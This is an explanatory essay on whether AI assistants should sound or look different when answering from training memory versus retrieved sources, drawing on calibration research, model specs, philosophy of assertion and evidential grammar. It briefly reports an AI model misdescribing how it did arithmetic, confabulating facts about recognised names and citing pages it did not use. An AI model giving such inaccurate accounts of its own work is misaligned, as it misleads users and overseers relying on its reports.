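# Should AI assistants sound different when answering from memory and from live sources?

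## Answers from memory and answers from live sources

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text, to answer questions in ordinary prose. The model gets facts from two main places. One is what it learned in training and can state without looking anything up, which researchers call parametric memory, or memory for short. The other is a live source, meaning a page, document or database that the assistant retrieves while answering.

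AI assistants tend to use the same assured tone whether they answer from memory or from live sources. If an assistant says that a museum opened in 1887 and closes at five on Sundays, the reader cannot tell from the sentence that the year came from training and the closing time from a web page retrieved that morning. Designers and researchers disagree about whether this matters, and about whether answers should sound different, or look different on the screen, depending on their source.

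"Memory" here means what a model retains from its training. Several assistants also have a separate "memory" feature, which saves notes about the user. Western University's *Using Web Search and Memory Functions to Make Your Chatbot Experience Safer* (2026) describes ChatGPT's version, a list of saved facts that the user can open and edit.

### Answering from memory

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes which word is likely to come next given all the text so far, picks one, and adds it. This computation uses billions of numbers, which the developer sets by running the model over a vast collection of text and adjusting them slightly whenever the model predicts the wrong word. If the capital of France appears often enough in that text, the model learns to give "Paris" a high probability where it is the right answer. The numbers don't include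 a record of which pages shaped them, so a fact from memory comes without a source, even when it is correct.

It can also arrive when the model has no fact to recall. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Claude's maker Anthropic, describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, that is on by default and makes the model reply that it lacks the information. A familiar name switches the circuit off, so the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signal, the model stated quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same error occurs without tampering when the model recognises a person's name but has no other information about them, and it then gives a plausible answer. A question about when a minor museum was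 founded seems a good candidate for this error, since the model may recognise the name but not have the date.

The main trouble may be failed recall rather than missing facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It tested whether a model could complete a fact when shown the passage leading up to it, and whether it could answer plain questions about the fact, in two phrasings and in both directions. In the paper's example, a model might be able to say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not name the band that played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 passed the first test on 95–98% of the facts, but failed the second on 25–33% of the facts when they had to answer immediately. Letting the models work through intermediate text before answering, which developers call thinking, recovered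 40–65% of the facts that they held but could not recall directly. Recall failed most often on obscure facts. Readers can't tell when it has failed, because they get a well-formed sentence either way.

### Answering from a live source

Retrieval adds a step before the writing. *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude, describes the process. The model reads the question and either answers it or issues a search query. The system runs the search and adds the results to the context window, which is the text available to the model, including the conversation so far. The model may search again, and in newer versions it can also write a short program to keep only the relevant passages. Then it writes the answer.

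When an assistant searches the web, it rarely uses the user's own question as the query. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. The assistant first searches for a string of keywords ending in the year, then for conference news on a single experimental drug, CHS-114.

After retrieving a page, the assistant writes its answer through the process already described, word by word and using the same numbers, but the input now also includes the page's text. This shared process largely explains why the two kinds of answer sound alike.

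Whether an assistant searches depends on the question. According to Anthropic, Claude searches for news, prices, scores and anything else that may have changed, and answers directly on established facts, mathematics and coding concepts. Developers can instruct it to search more or less often. Users can turn search on, but a Western University guide reports that Claude sometimes still doesn't search unless the prompt asks it to. The guide compares ChatGPT's and Claude's answers about diseases of cichlid fish with search off and then on. ChatGPT gave some of the same facts both times, but its answer with search on had links.

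### When one sentence draws on both

Under rules like Anthropic's, a question about a museum's Sunday hours triggers a search, but a question about its founding date may not. If a user asks about both, the search may return a visitor page that lists the hours but not the founding date. The model then fills in the year from memory and gives it in the same sentence as the hours it found online.

Even when an assistant has searched and the fact appears on the retrieved page, its answer may have come from memory. Usually the page and the model's memory agree, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. Researchers therefore test cases where the two conflict. In one test in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026), the supplied text gives an object's colour as purple, while the model is more likely to answer green from memory. The answer changes with how authoritative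 the text appears. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran similar tests on 31 models, starting with false statements about the capitals of countries. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, as did models answering about better-known places, but there were many exceptions. Changing only the phrasing of the question could change a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points.

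A sample response in Anthropic's documentation shows how hard it is to tell which parts of an answer came from a live source and which came from memory. Asked when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, the model finds his Wikipedia page and writes a sentence giving his birth date and his birthplace, Petoskey, Michigan. A citation covers the whole sentence, but the excerpt stored with it includes the date and ends before any mention of Petoskey. The birthplace may have come from further down the page or from memory, and the citation would look the same either way. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) distinguishes two things a citation implies, that the page supports the claim and that the model got the claim from the page. It found that the second was false for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could be tested, depending on the model.

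Besides memory and the web, an assistant can base an answer on the user's own files, on reasoning, or on calculation. According to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, the links under a Gemini answer may lead to public websites, files the user has uploaded, or the user's own emails and documents. Anthropic's study gives an example of reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated "Texas" and then "Austin", and when the researchers swapped in California, the answer became Sacramento. The same model calculated 36 plus 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the approximate sum and the other determining the last digit, but when asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. An answer can also combine several of these sources. For example, if a user asks an assistant to look up two share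 prices and compare the companies' price-to-earnings ratios, the resulting figure may not appear on any page.

### Where a claim came from and how likely it is to be right

Provenance is where a claim in an answer came from, whether memory, a live source, the user's files, or the model's own reasoning or calculation. It is separate from confidence, which is how likely the claim is to be right. Claims from either memory or a live source can be likely or unlikely to be right, but people easily confuse provenance with confidence and treat memory as guesswork and web pages as fact.

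| | Sure | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | "Water freezes at 0 °C at normal pressure." | "The town has about 40,000 people, I think, but I may be off." |
| Live source | "The pharmacy's website lists a 9 pm closing time for today." | "One blog gives a new address for the pharmacy, but the pharmacy's own site still has the old one." |

A search would not make the sentence about water more trustworthy. The blog is a live source, but a reader would still be right to call before setting out. Measurement is needed to compare the overall accuracy of answers from memory and from live sources, and the result varies by subject. But the table is enough to show that an answer's origin can't be used as a substitute for its accuracy.

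A source mark is any wording or visual sign that shows where a claim came from. A confidence mark indicates how likely the claim is to be right, and a hedge is a confidence mark in words, such as "I'm not sure, but". Some everyday phrases do both, such as "as far as I remember", which attributes a claim to memory and also expresses doubt.

In the earlier example of an invented museum, the assistant has the founding date from memory and has just retrieved the closing time from the museum's website. Here are four versions of its answer.

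- In one uniform register, register being the overall manner of an answer, including its tone and apparent certainty: "The museum was founded in 1887 and closes at 5 pm on Sundays."
- With a hedge: "The museum was founded in 1887, though I'm not certain of the year, and closes at 5 pm on Sundays."
- With source wording: "From memory, the museum was founded in 1887; its website today gives 5 pm as the Sunday closing time."
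- With an on-screen mark: "The museum was founded in 1887 ⟨memory⟩ and closes at 5 pm on Sundays ⟨museum website, today⟩."

Readers can see from the hedged sentence that the year is uncertain, but not why. The doubt could come from a faint memory or from two web pages that disagree, and a reader who wanted to check would have to start from scratch. With source wording, readers know where to check the closing time, but they can't tell whether the year is doubtful or as certain as the freezing point of water. The on-screen mark gives them the same information as source wording without changing the prose.

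OpenAI's developer guide describes citations that record the character positions where the cited text starts and ends, so a citation can cover just half a sentence. But current products are less precise about what their links mean. Google says Gemini's links lead to content "related to" parts of the response, without saying that those parts came from that content. A missing link also doesn't show that an answer came from memory, since it can be missing for other reasons.

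There are three competing views on whether an assistant's wording should show where a claim came from. The first is that the assistant should use the same voice for every claim, whatever its source. The second is that the wording should tell the reader the source, as people do when they separate what they remember from what they have just looked up. The third is that the prose can stay the same while the interface shows the source. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position to the third view, proposing to show readers how much checked evidence supports a text.

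### How to tell whether a mark helps

Choosing between these views requires a measure of success. The usual goal is trust calibration, the match between how far people trust answers and how often those answers are right. Greater trust alone is not enough, because the assistant may be wrong. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) takes the idea, which predates chatbots, from Lee and See's model of trust in automation, in which trust should match what a system can and cannot do. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for experiments on trust, subtracts the system's estimated trustworthiness from the person's trust. A large positive result counts as over-trust and a large negative one as under-trust.

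Trust is an attitude, however, and the harm comes from behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and argue for separating the two, since a person may distrust a system and still have to depend on it. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 16 cases of overreliance and 4 of underreliance. The user accepted 92 answers when only 80 were right, so they trust the assistant somewhat too much overall. Discernment, the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, is more informative. Here it is 15 percentage points, because the user accepted 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

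The share of answers a user accepts can exactly match the assistant's accuracy even when the user cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Imagine a second user who accepts 80 of the 100 answers at random, matching the assistant's 80% accuracy. On average, this user accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, which is 80% of each.

People can do worse than chance at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard trivia questions along with an AI's answers, some of them deliberately wrong. When participants saw only the answer, they agreed with 67.2% of the right ones and 78.2% of the wrong ones, a discernment of minus 11 points. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the wrong answers probably matched what many participants would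 have guessed. When the answers included links to sources, participants agreed with 73.4% of the right ones and 68.2% of the wrong ones, a discernment of plus 5.2 points.

A mark can therefore change how much people trust an assistant without helping them use it better. The table shows two hypothetical marks applied to the first user.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Discernment |
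|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 76 (95%) | 16 (80%) | 15 points |
| A mark that lowers trust in every answer equally | 60 (75%) | 12 (60%) | 15 points |
| A mark that lowers trust mainly in wrong answers | 72 (90%) | 8 (40%) | 50 points |

The blanket mark would look like a success in a study that measured only overreliance, because the user accepts four fewer wrong answers. But the user also accepts 16 fewer right answers. If the mark instead made the user reject a random quarter of the answers they had accepted, 57 right answers and 12 wrong ones would remain, and discernment would fall to about 11 points.

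Misinformation researchers ran into this problem earlier. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) recommend judging an intervention by how well people tell true content from false. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, accordingly reports this ability, called discernment, separately from any general tendency to disbelieve news. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments that found such a general effect, in which an "AI-generated" label made people rate news headlines as less accurate even when the headlines were true.

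Blanket caution can still be worthwhile where errors are very harmful. In the table, it avoids four mistakes but loses 16 right answers, which is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as losing a right one. That may well be true for a drug dose, but it probably isn't for a museum's closing time.

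## The case for one voice whatever the source

On this view, an assistant should tell readers how likely it is to be right and otherwise keep the same voice, whether it remembered the answer or looked it up. It would hedge both a half-remembered date and a claim from a doubtful web page, and would plainly state both the freezing point of water and a closing time from a pharmacy's own website. This isn't a defence of the assured tone that assistants tend to use now.

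OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025), a public document on how its models should behave, comes close to this position. Its rule of thumb is that a model should voice uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The factors to weigh are how unsure the model is and how much harm a wrong answer could do, and the source of the answer isn't among them.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

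1. The reader has to decide whether to act on the answer.
2. What the reader needs for that decision is the chance that the answer is right.
3. A well-calibrated confidence mark already takes the source into account. (Well-calibrated means, for example, that 80% of the claims marked "80% sure" turn out to be right.)
4. So a source mark makes the answer longer and the decision no better.

One voice is appealing because, for a given chance that an answer is right, its source doesn't change whether it is worth acting on. Suppose a successful trip to the museum is three times as good as a wasted trip is bad. If *p* is the chance that the assistant has the closing time right, the trip is worthwhile when 3*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 25%. A closing time that is 60% likely to be right therefore justifies the trip whether it came from training or from a web page.

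The source is also a poor stand-in for *p*, as the earlier table of sure and unsure claims showed. One of OpenAI's examples concerns MD5 hashes, 32-character strings that a standard formula produces from any text. Without a tool to compute them, a model can only answer from memory. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model can recall it, and OpenAI accepts the bare string as a good answer. For the hash of "gremlin", OpenAI wants the model to admit that it isn't sure and recommend a proper tool.

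### What a confidence mark can leave out

The premise about confidence requires more than ordinary calibration. An assistant might mark 200 claims as "80% sure", 100 from memory and 100 from live sources. If 70 of the memory claims and 90 of the live ones are right, the mark is perfectly calibrated overall, at 160 out of 200, but it hides an important difference in accuracy between the two groups. The table assumes a reader who gains one point by acting on a right answer and loses three by acting on a wrong one, and who should therefore act only when an answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

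| What the reader sees | Claims acted on | Right | Wrong | Net points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "80% sure" on every claim | 200 | 160 | 40 | 40 |
| "80% sure" and the source | 100 | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| "70% sure" or "90% sure", no source | 100 | 90 | 10 | 60 |

The source mark helps here if the reader knows that this assistant's memory is less reliable than its live sources. (The numbers are invented.) But a better confidence mark helps just as much, and the reader doesn't need to know which source is weaker. The one-voice view therefore needs an assistant whose confidence is calibrated separately for memory and for live sources, which is hard to achieve. One way to estimate confidence is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, this can't catch a false answer that the model gives every time.

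Better calibration also can't account for what the reader knows and the assistant doesn't. Say the assistant is 90% sure that the museum closes at five, and the reader has heard that the hours changed last week. If the assistant's answer came from training, the reader should discount most of that confidence. If it came from the museum's website this morning, the news hardly matters. Or say the reader has already seen "5 pm" on the website and asks the assistant for a second opinion. If the assistant read the same page, its answer adds no new evidence, however sure it is. In both cases the reader needs to know the source to combine the answer with what they already know. A supporter of one voice could reply that most people ask because they know very little about the answer. That seems fair for a museum's founding date, but less so for anything in the reader's own line of work.

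### Readers who check and readers who don't

A confidence mark also has to mean the same thing to the reader as to the designer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock answers about a medicine's side effects, with confidence marks such as "85%". Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between these meanings during one interview.

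Eight people are too few to show how common each reading is. But the "double-checked" reading is awkward for the one-voice view, because it means a reader can mistake a statement of confidence for a statement about the source. If an assistant truthfully gave 95% for a fact from memory, this reader would think it had looked the fact up.

Many interviewees also said confidence alone wasn't enough, and asked for sources so they could see why an answer got its rating. Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American adults who use chatbots at least monthly. Nearly 95% said they verified answers some of the time. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot supplied, and reading what other people had written online. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common, though this may reflect what chatbots offer as much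 as what people want.

Many readers can check a claim before acting on it, so the premise that the reader only decides whether to act is too narrow. Confidence helps with the choice to check too. One interviewee said he would know from it "how much research I should put in myself". But he wouldn't know from it where to start or how long the check would take. In the survey, 52% of respondents said they check before passing information on. Someone who repeats a fact to a colleague may well have to say where it came from, and the assistant's 90% confidence is a weak substitute for a source.

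The argument is strongest when users can't check the answer. A cook with wet hands asks a voice assistant how long to boil an egg, or a driver asks whether the next petrol station is open. They have to decide whether to act on the answer, and almost the only information they can use is how likely it is to be right. The same is true of people who could check but don't. One of the interviewees said she would click on a source, but probably not if she were in a rush. Only 14 of the 1,000 survey respondents said that they always verified answers, so almost everyone sometimes relies on an answer without checking it.

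Even for them, a confidence mark may help only modestly. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that confidence marks and source marks both had small effects on how participants saw a chatbot, and that these effects disappeared once participants learned whether its answer was right. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whichever mark was used.

### Mixed sentences, repeated marks and lost trust

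One practical argument for one voice is that a single sentence often draws on several sources, as in the earlier example of Claude Shannon's birth date and birthplace. Calculations are even harder to mark by source. A price-to-earnings ratio might divide a share price from a web page by a remembered earnings figure, and no single source mark would describe the result accurately. The assistant can, however, combine its confidence in the two inputs. If it is 95% sure of the price and 90% sure of the earnings, and errors in the two are independent, it should be about 86% sure that both are right. It can then give the reader a single confidence figure for the ratio.

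Length is a weaker argument than it looks, because a hedge adds about as many words as a source mark. In the museum example, the plain sentence has 13 words, the version with source wording has 19, and the hedged version has 20. Hedging saves words only because fewer claims need it, since every claim has a source but only some are doubtful. An answer with thirty claims, three of them doubtful, needs three hedges or thirty source marks.

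Readers who see thirty marks might also learn to skip them. ChatGPT already carries a general disclaimer that users should check important facts, but it is the same for every answer, so it can't help anyone decide which facts to check. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Spearing and colleagues in which advance warnings about AI's fallibility lowered people's trust in the system as a whole but didn't reduce their reliance on particular misleading articles. Marks on single claims might work better than those general warnings. It is reasonable to guess that readers would stop noticing source marks, and a designer could reduce that risk by marking only the exceptions. Readers may also stop noticing hedges if an assistant hedges too often.

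There is more research on whether a label lowers trust in true statements, but it concerns a different label, one that attributes content to AI. Altay and Gilardi's 2024 experiments, mentioned earlier, found that an "AI-generated" label made true headlines seem less accurate, even when people had written them. Zhang and colleagues call this effect a "transparency penalty" and cite later studies with similar results. Buder and colleagues found in 2024 that people judged identical advertisements more critically when a label attributed them to AI. Cheong and colleagues in 2025 and Nakano and colleagues in 2026 reported that disclosing AI's involvement made content seem less trustworthy even when its quality stayed the same.

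It's unclear how far the research on AI labels applies to source marks. "Made with AI" tells readers who or what wrote a text, which chatbot users already know, while a source mark separates the claims within one answer. "From memory" could still lower trust as the AI label does if readers take it to mean "I'm guessing", and they would then doubt the freezing point of water for no good reason. "From the museum's website" could raise trust, even in pages that are wrong. The research on AI labels doesn't show that source marks make readers doubt true claims, but it is a good reason to test for that effect before adding them everywhere.

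Confidence marks lower trust as well, of course. The difference is that a calibrated one lowers it mainly where the answer deserves less.

### What companies tell their models

In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI wants models to express doubt in ordinary conversational language and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them, though most of Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred percentages. A model with a decent guess should use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be". It should round uncertain quantities or give a range. For the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, OpenAI accepts "over 100 species" and rejects "127 species".

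OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Because a hedged right answer ranks below a confident one, this ranking counts against hedging everything that comes from memory.

OpenAI's guidance has a model mention its source when the source explains its doubt, with phrases such as "If my sources are correct" and "If my information is up to date". It similarly treats the knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, as a possible cause of uncertainty, and normally allows a model to tell users its cutoff. When there is no doubt, the model needn't mention its source. For example, a model asked for the hash of "hello" may give only the hash, or add that the hash is widespread on the web and that it recalls it. Adding "If I remember correctly" counts as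 a minor fault, presumably because it casts doubt on a right answer.

OpenAI treats answers from live sources differently. When a user asks for the population of Paraguay, the model should search. OpenAI's sample answer gives the date of the estimate and names Worldometer and the United Nations as its basis. The rejected answer gives a lower figure as the current population and attributes it to the 2022 census. Although that answer also names a source, OpenAI rejects it because the model's knowledge is probably out of date. In an example about school test scores, the model searches, names the College Board's annual report in the text and adds a citation.

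OpenAI has since revised the document. It added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The current edition, dated 29 October 2026, has a new structure built around five values, which OpenAI describes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of these is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That would presumably rule out implying that the model ran a search when it didn't. The revision also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, and style should now depend more on users' preferences, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared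 the old and new editions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for Claude, emphasizes character and virtue where OpenAI's uses rules. Anthropic and Google also show sources through the product itself, with citations attached to Claude's sentences and links under Gemini's answers.

OpenAI's published examples follow the one-voice view only in part. For facts from memory, they follow it closely, because the wording depends on the model's confidence and naming the source is optional. For facts from a search, they name the source in the prose. A reader might infer that an answer without a named source came from memory, but nothing in the examples makes that inference reliable.

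Actual answers may differ from the examples. Cornelißen reports OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A March 2026 update to ChatGPT's GPT-5.3 Instant model also aimed to cut both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", which pushes answers from either source towards the same middle register. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, the advice on uncertainty was only a "guideline", the weakest kind of instruction in the document, so users could ask for a source to be named in every sentence.

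## The case for wording that tells the source

Supporters of source wording want an assistant to say by default, in the sentence itself, where a claim came from. OpenAI's October 2025 guidance left this to the user. Supporters can accept that readers need to know how likely an answer is to be right, but they think readers also need to know where it came from.

1. By stating something flatly, an assistant presents it as something it knows.
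2. Readers who might act on a claim need to know how it could be wrong and how to check it, as well as how likely it is to be right.
3. Claims from memory and claims from live sources tend to go wrong in different ways, and different checks catch the errors.
4. So an assistant should word the two differently.

### What people hear in a flat statement

The first premise comes from the philosophy of assertion. In *Knowing and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argued that people should assert only what they know. That would explain why "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true, and why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any statement. Williamson also discusses lotteries. If a friend holds one of a million tickets and nobody has seen the result, "Your ticket lost" is 99.9999% likely to be true, but saying it flatly on the odds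 alone still seems wrong. If that's right, people take a flat statement to mean more than "very probable", and an assistant that drops its hedges whenever it is confident enough may imply a basis it doesn't have.

Other philosophers want a looser rule. Jennifer Lackey holds that a speaker may assert whatever it is reasonable for them to believe. Her example is a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it because she recognises how strong the evidence is. She asserts it properly without believing it, and so without knowing it. An assistant is arguably in a similar position, since its statements can rest on good evidence whether or not it believes or knows anything. Under Lackey's rule, a flat statement from reliable memory is proper, and the first premise weakens to the claim that a flat statement presents its content as well supported. The argument probably still works,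 because the reader can't tell what the support is.

*The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* (Mahr and Csibra, 2021) also provides some evidence about what listeners assume. In the study, 427 people read short scenes. In one, the reader has missed a Boston Celtics game and gets conflicting accounts from two brothers. A brother might say "I saw that the Lakers won by two points", replace "I saw" with "Somebody told me", or state the result without giving a source. Participants rated how much they believed each speaker from 1 to 6. "Somebody told me" lowered belief by 1.73 points compared with the bare statement. "I saw" raised it by only 0.25, too little to pass the study's threshold for a reliable difference.

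A second experiment suggested why. After making the same ratings, 183 people took a surprise test on what each speaker had said about their source. When they misremembered a statement that gave no source, they recalled it as "I saw" 86% of the time. Listeners seem to assume the best available source when the speaker gives none.

This is good support for the first premise when the speaker is a person. But the brothers were describing a game they could have watched, and nobody thinks an assistant attended a museum opening. We can only guess what source readers assume an assistant used. Some may assume it searched, like the chatbot user in the previous section who thought high confidence meant the system had double-checked.

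An older dispute about testimony bears on the second premise. On the view philosophers associate with David Hume, being told something doesn't justify believing it unless the hearer has some further reason to think the speaker reliable. On Thomas Reid's view, the hearer may believe it unless something counts against it. Reid's view challenges the premise, because a reader who may believe a plain answer doesn't need to know its basis. But assistants sometimes supply plausible details about people whose names they merely recognise. A follower of Reid could reasonably count that against an assistant's answers about obscure facts, but not against its answer about the boiling point of water.

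### When equal confidence calls for different actions

Suppose two answers are each 80% likely to be right, and acting on a wrong one wastes 20 minutes of the reader's time, perhaps on a walk to a closed shop. Accepting either answer unchecked wastes an average of 4 minutes (20% of 20). One answer links to its source, and the reader can check it in half a minute. The other comes from memory without a source, and checking it takes 5 minutes because the reader first has to find somewhere to look.

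| | Expected loss if unchecked | Time to check | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a linked page | 4 minutes | 0.5 minutes | Check it |
| Answer from memory, no source | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | Accept the risk |

Both answers would get the same confidence mark, so a reader with only that mark couldn't choose the best action for each. The example assumes that a check catches every error and gives the reader the right answer without further effort.

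In general, checking is worthwhile when *c* < *q*(1 − *p*)*L*, where *c* is the time a check takes, *p* is the chance that the answer is right, *L* is the time lost by acting on a wrong answer, and *q* is the share of errors that a check catches. If checks catch every error (*q* = 1) and a wrong answer loses the reader 20 minutes, the reader should check the linked answer unless it is more than 97.5% likely to be right, and should check the unsourced one only if it is less than 75% likely to be right. Between those two figures, only the linked answer is worth checking, because it is quicker to check.

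It is generous to assume that checking the linked page catches every error. A reader can discover that the assistant misread the page, but if the page itself is wrong, the check will only confirm the mistake. Even so, a half-minute check is worthwhile if at least one error in eight is a misreading, since one eighth of the 4-minute loss is half a minute.

A defender of one voice could reasonably reply that the example is about how hard the answer is to check, not where it came from. For this decision, an assistant could just as well say "about 80% sure; the shop's website would confirm it" without revealing whether it had looked at the website. That wouldn't help the reader from the previous section, who has already seen the website and wants to know whether the assistant's answer adds anything. Wording that tells the source covers both cases with one phrase, although a link on the screen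 might too.

### Different errors need different checks

The third premise is about how each kind of answer fails. The museum example gives a case of each.

| Source | What went wrong | In the museum example | A check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Staleness | The museum changed its Sunday hours after the model's training | Look for anything more recent |
| Memory | Confusion | The founding year belongs to another museum with a similar name | Look up this museum by name |
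| Live source | Bad page | A travel site lists the wrong hours | Find the museum's own page |
| Live source | Misread page | The assistant took Saturday's hours for Sunday's | Open the page that it used |

A reader who knows that a closing time came from a page can start by checking that page. If the closing time came from memory, the reader can reasonably worry that it's out of date. A founding date such as 1887 doesn't go out of date, so if it came from memory, the main concern is that the assistant confused it with something else.

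Answers from memory and from live sources can have the same faults, however. Models learn from bad pages as well as good ones, so a mistake in memory may have started on the web. A page that nobody has edited since 2019 can also be more out of date than the model's training data. The source therefore only suggests which fault to look for first, and specific wording makes it a better guide. For a museum's opening hours, "as of my training data, which ends in January" is more useful than "from memory", and "the museum's website, updated last week" is more useful than "a website".

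### Languages that require a source

In at least a quarter of recorded languages, the grammar includes evidentials, forms that mark how the speaker knows something. In Turkish, a well-studied case, speakers choose between two verb endings for past events, *-DI* and *-mIş* (the capitals stand for sounds that change to fit the rest of the word). By the textbook rule, *-DI* is for events the speaker witnessed, and *-mIş* is for events the speaker heard about or inferred. "Ahmet Ali'yi gördü" means that Ahmet saw Ali and the speaker was there. "Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş" means that Ahmet apparently or reportedly saw Ali. Tosun, Vaid and Geraci (2013), in *Does obligatory linguistic marking of source of evidence affect source memory?*, list other uses of *-mIş*, including expressing surprise and telling jokes, myths and dreams.

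Evidentials show that people can mark their sources constantly in ordinary talk by adding a syllable. English has no such ending, so an assistant writing in English needs a phrase instead. The Turkish ending also depends on whether the speaker witnessed the event. A language model witnessed neither the museum's founding nor its closing time, so by the textbook rule both halves of the museum sentence would take *-mIş*. The Turkish precedent therefore supports marking sources in general, but it doesn't show that people care about the difference between remembering and looking up.

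Turkish speakers don't follow the textbook rule very closely either. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to supply the last word of sentences that named an outside source. Some sources were trustworthy ("According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water …") and others less so ("According to the lady next door, the water …"). The speaker hadn't witnessed the event in either case, so the rule calls for *-mIş* in both.

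| Named source | *-DI* | *-mIş* | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trusted | 48.5% | 23.1% | 28.4% |
| Less trusted | 36.5% | 33.9% | 29.5% |

*-DI* was the more common ending even for the neighbour, and its lead was much larger for the municipality. The sources differed in trustworthiness but not in type. Evidentials therefore mark the speaker's commitment, or how far they vouch for the claim, as well as the source. Fitneva (2001) had earlier argued in *Epistemic marking and reliability judgments* that Bulgarian forms mark the source of information and not the speaker's attitude to it. That may hold for Bulgarian, but such a clean division is hard to reconcile with the Turkish results.

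This is a problem for source wording in English. If Turkish speakers use a form that grammar books describe as marking source to show commitment as well, English readers will probably also hear doubt in "from memory", the concern raised in the previous section. An assistant could prevent this by stating both its source and its certainty, as in "From memory, but I'm certain of it", though this makes the sentence longer.

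Karakaş and Şimşek also gave a larger set of these sentences to ten language models, all fairly small by current standards. A few shifted in the same direction as people in some formats, but when the models had to choose between the two endings, no model's shift remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. A later section covers the separate question of whether a model can identify which source it used.

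### Whether listeners believe marked claims less

People do judge a statement's reliability by how its wording marks the source, at least when the mark points to an unnamed or indirect source. Aleksova (2019), in *Indirect Evidentials and Degrees of Reliability (on Data from Bulgarian)*, gave 171 students a story in which Ivan wants to find two friends the next morning. Martin tells him one place and Kaloyan another, using different verb forms, and the students said which of them Ivan believed. Bulgarian has a direct form, one for reports, one for inferences and one for reports that the speaker doubts. Between 85% and 89% of students chose the speaker who used the direct form, whichever form the other speaker used. When the choice was between a report and an inference, students split almost evenly, 48% to 52%.

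Only 22% of students trusted the speaker who used the form for doubted reports over one who used the neutral report form. But when each was compared with the direct form, the doubted form did no worse than the neutral one. Marking a claim as indirect seems to have caused most of the loss of trust, and adding doubt seems to have lowered trust only a little further. Each comparison had only around 30 students, though, and making people choose between two speakers probably exaggerates small differences in trust.

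If readers trusted every marked claim from an assistant less, the effect would be like that of the blanket mark in the first section, which prevented more right answers than wrong ones. Source wording helps only if readers adjust their trust to the kind of claim, and there is some hint that they can. According to Aleksova, Bulgarian children in Fitneva's 2001 experiments chose between a report and an inference. Among nine- and ten-year-olds, 75% believed the report when asked where a friend had gone, and 67% believed the inference when asked what the friend had done. Among six- and seven-year-olds, the figures were 58% and 54%. Aleksova objects that some of the verb forms were ambiguous, and her own students, who also answered a "where" question, showed no such preference for reports.

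*The role of evidentiality in Bulgarian children's reliability judgments* (Fitneva, 2008), a later study of 96 children, found that nine-year-olds favoured information from perception over information from reasoning, while six-year-olds did the opposite. The older children could also favour first-hand over second-hand information. So people seem to learn what a source mark implies, and readers might also need time to learn a new kind of mark, such as "from memory" in an assistant's answer.

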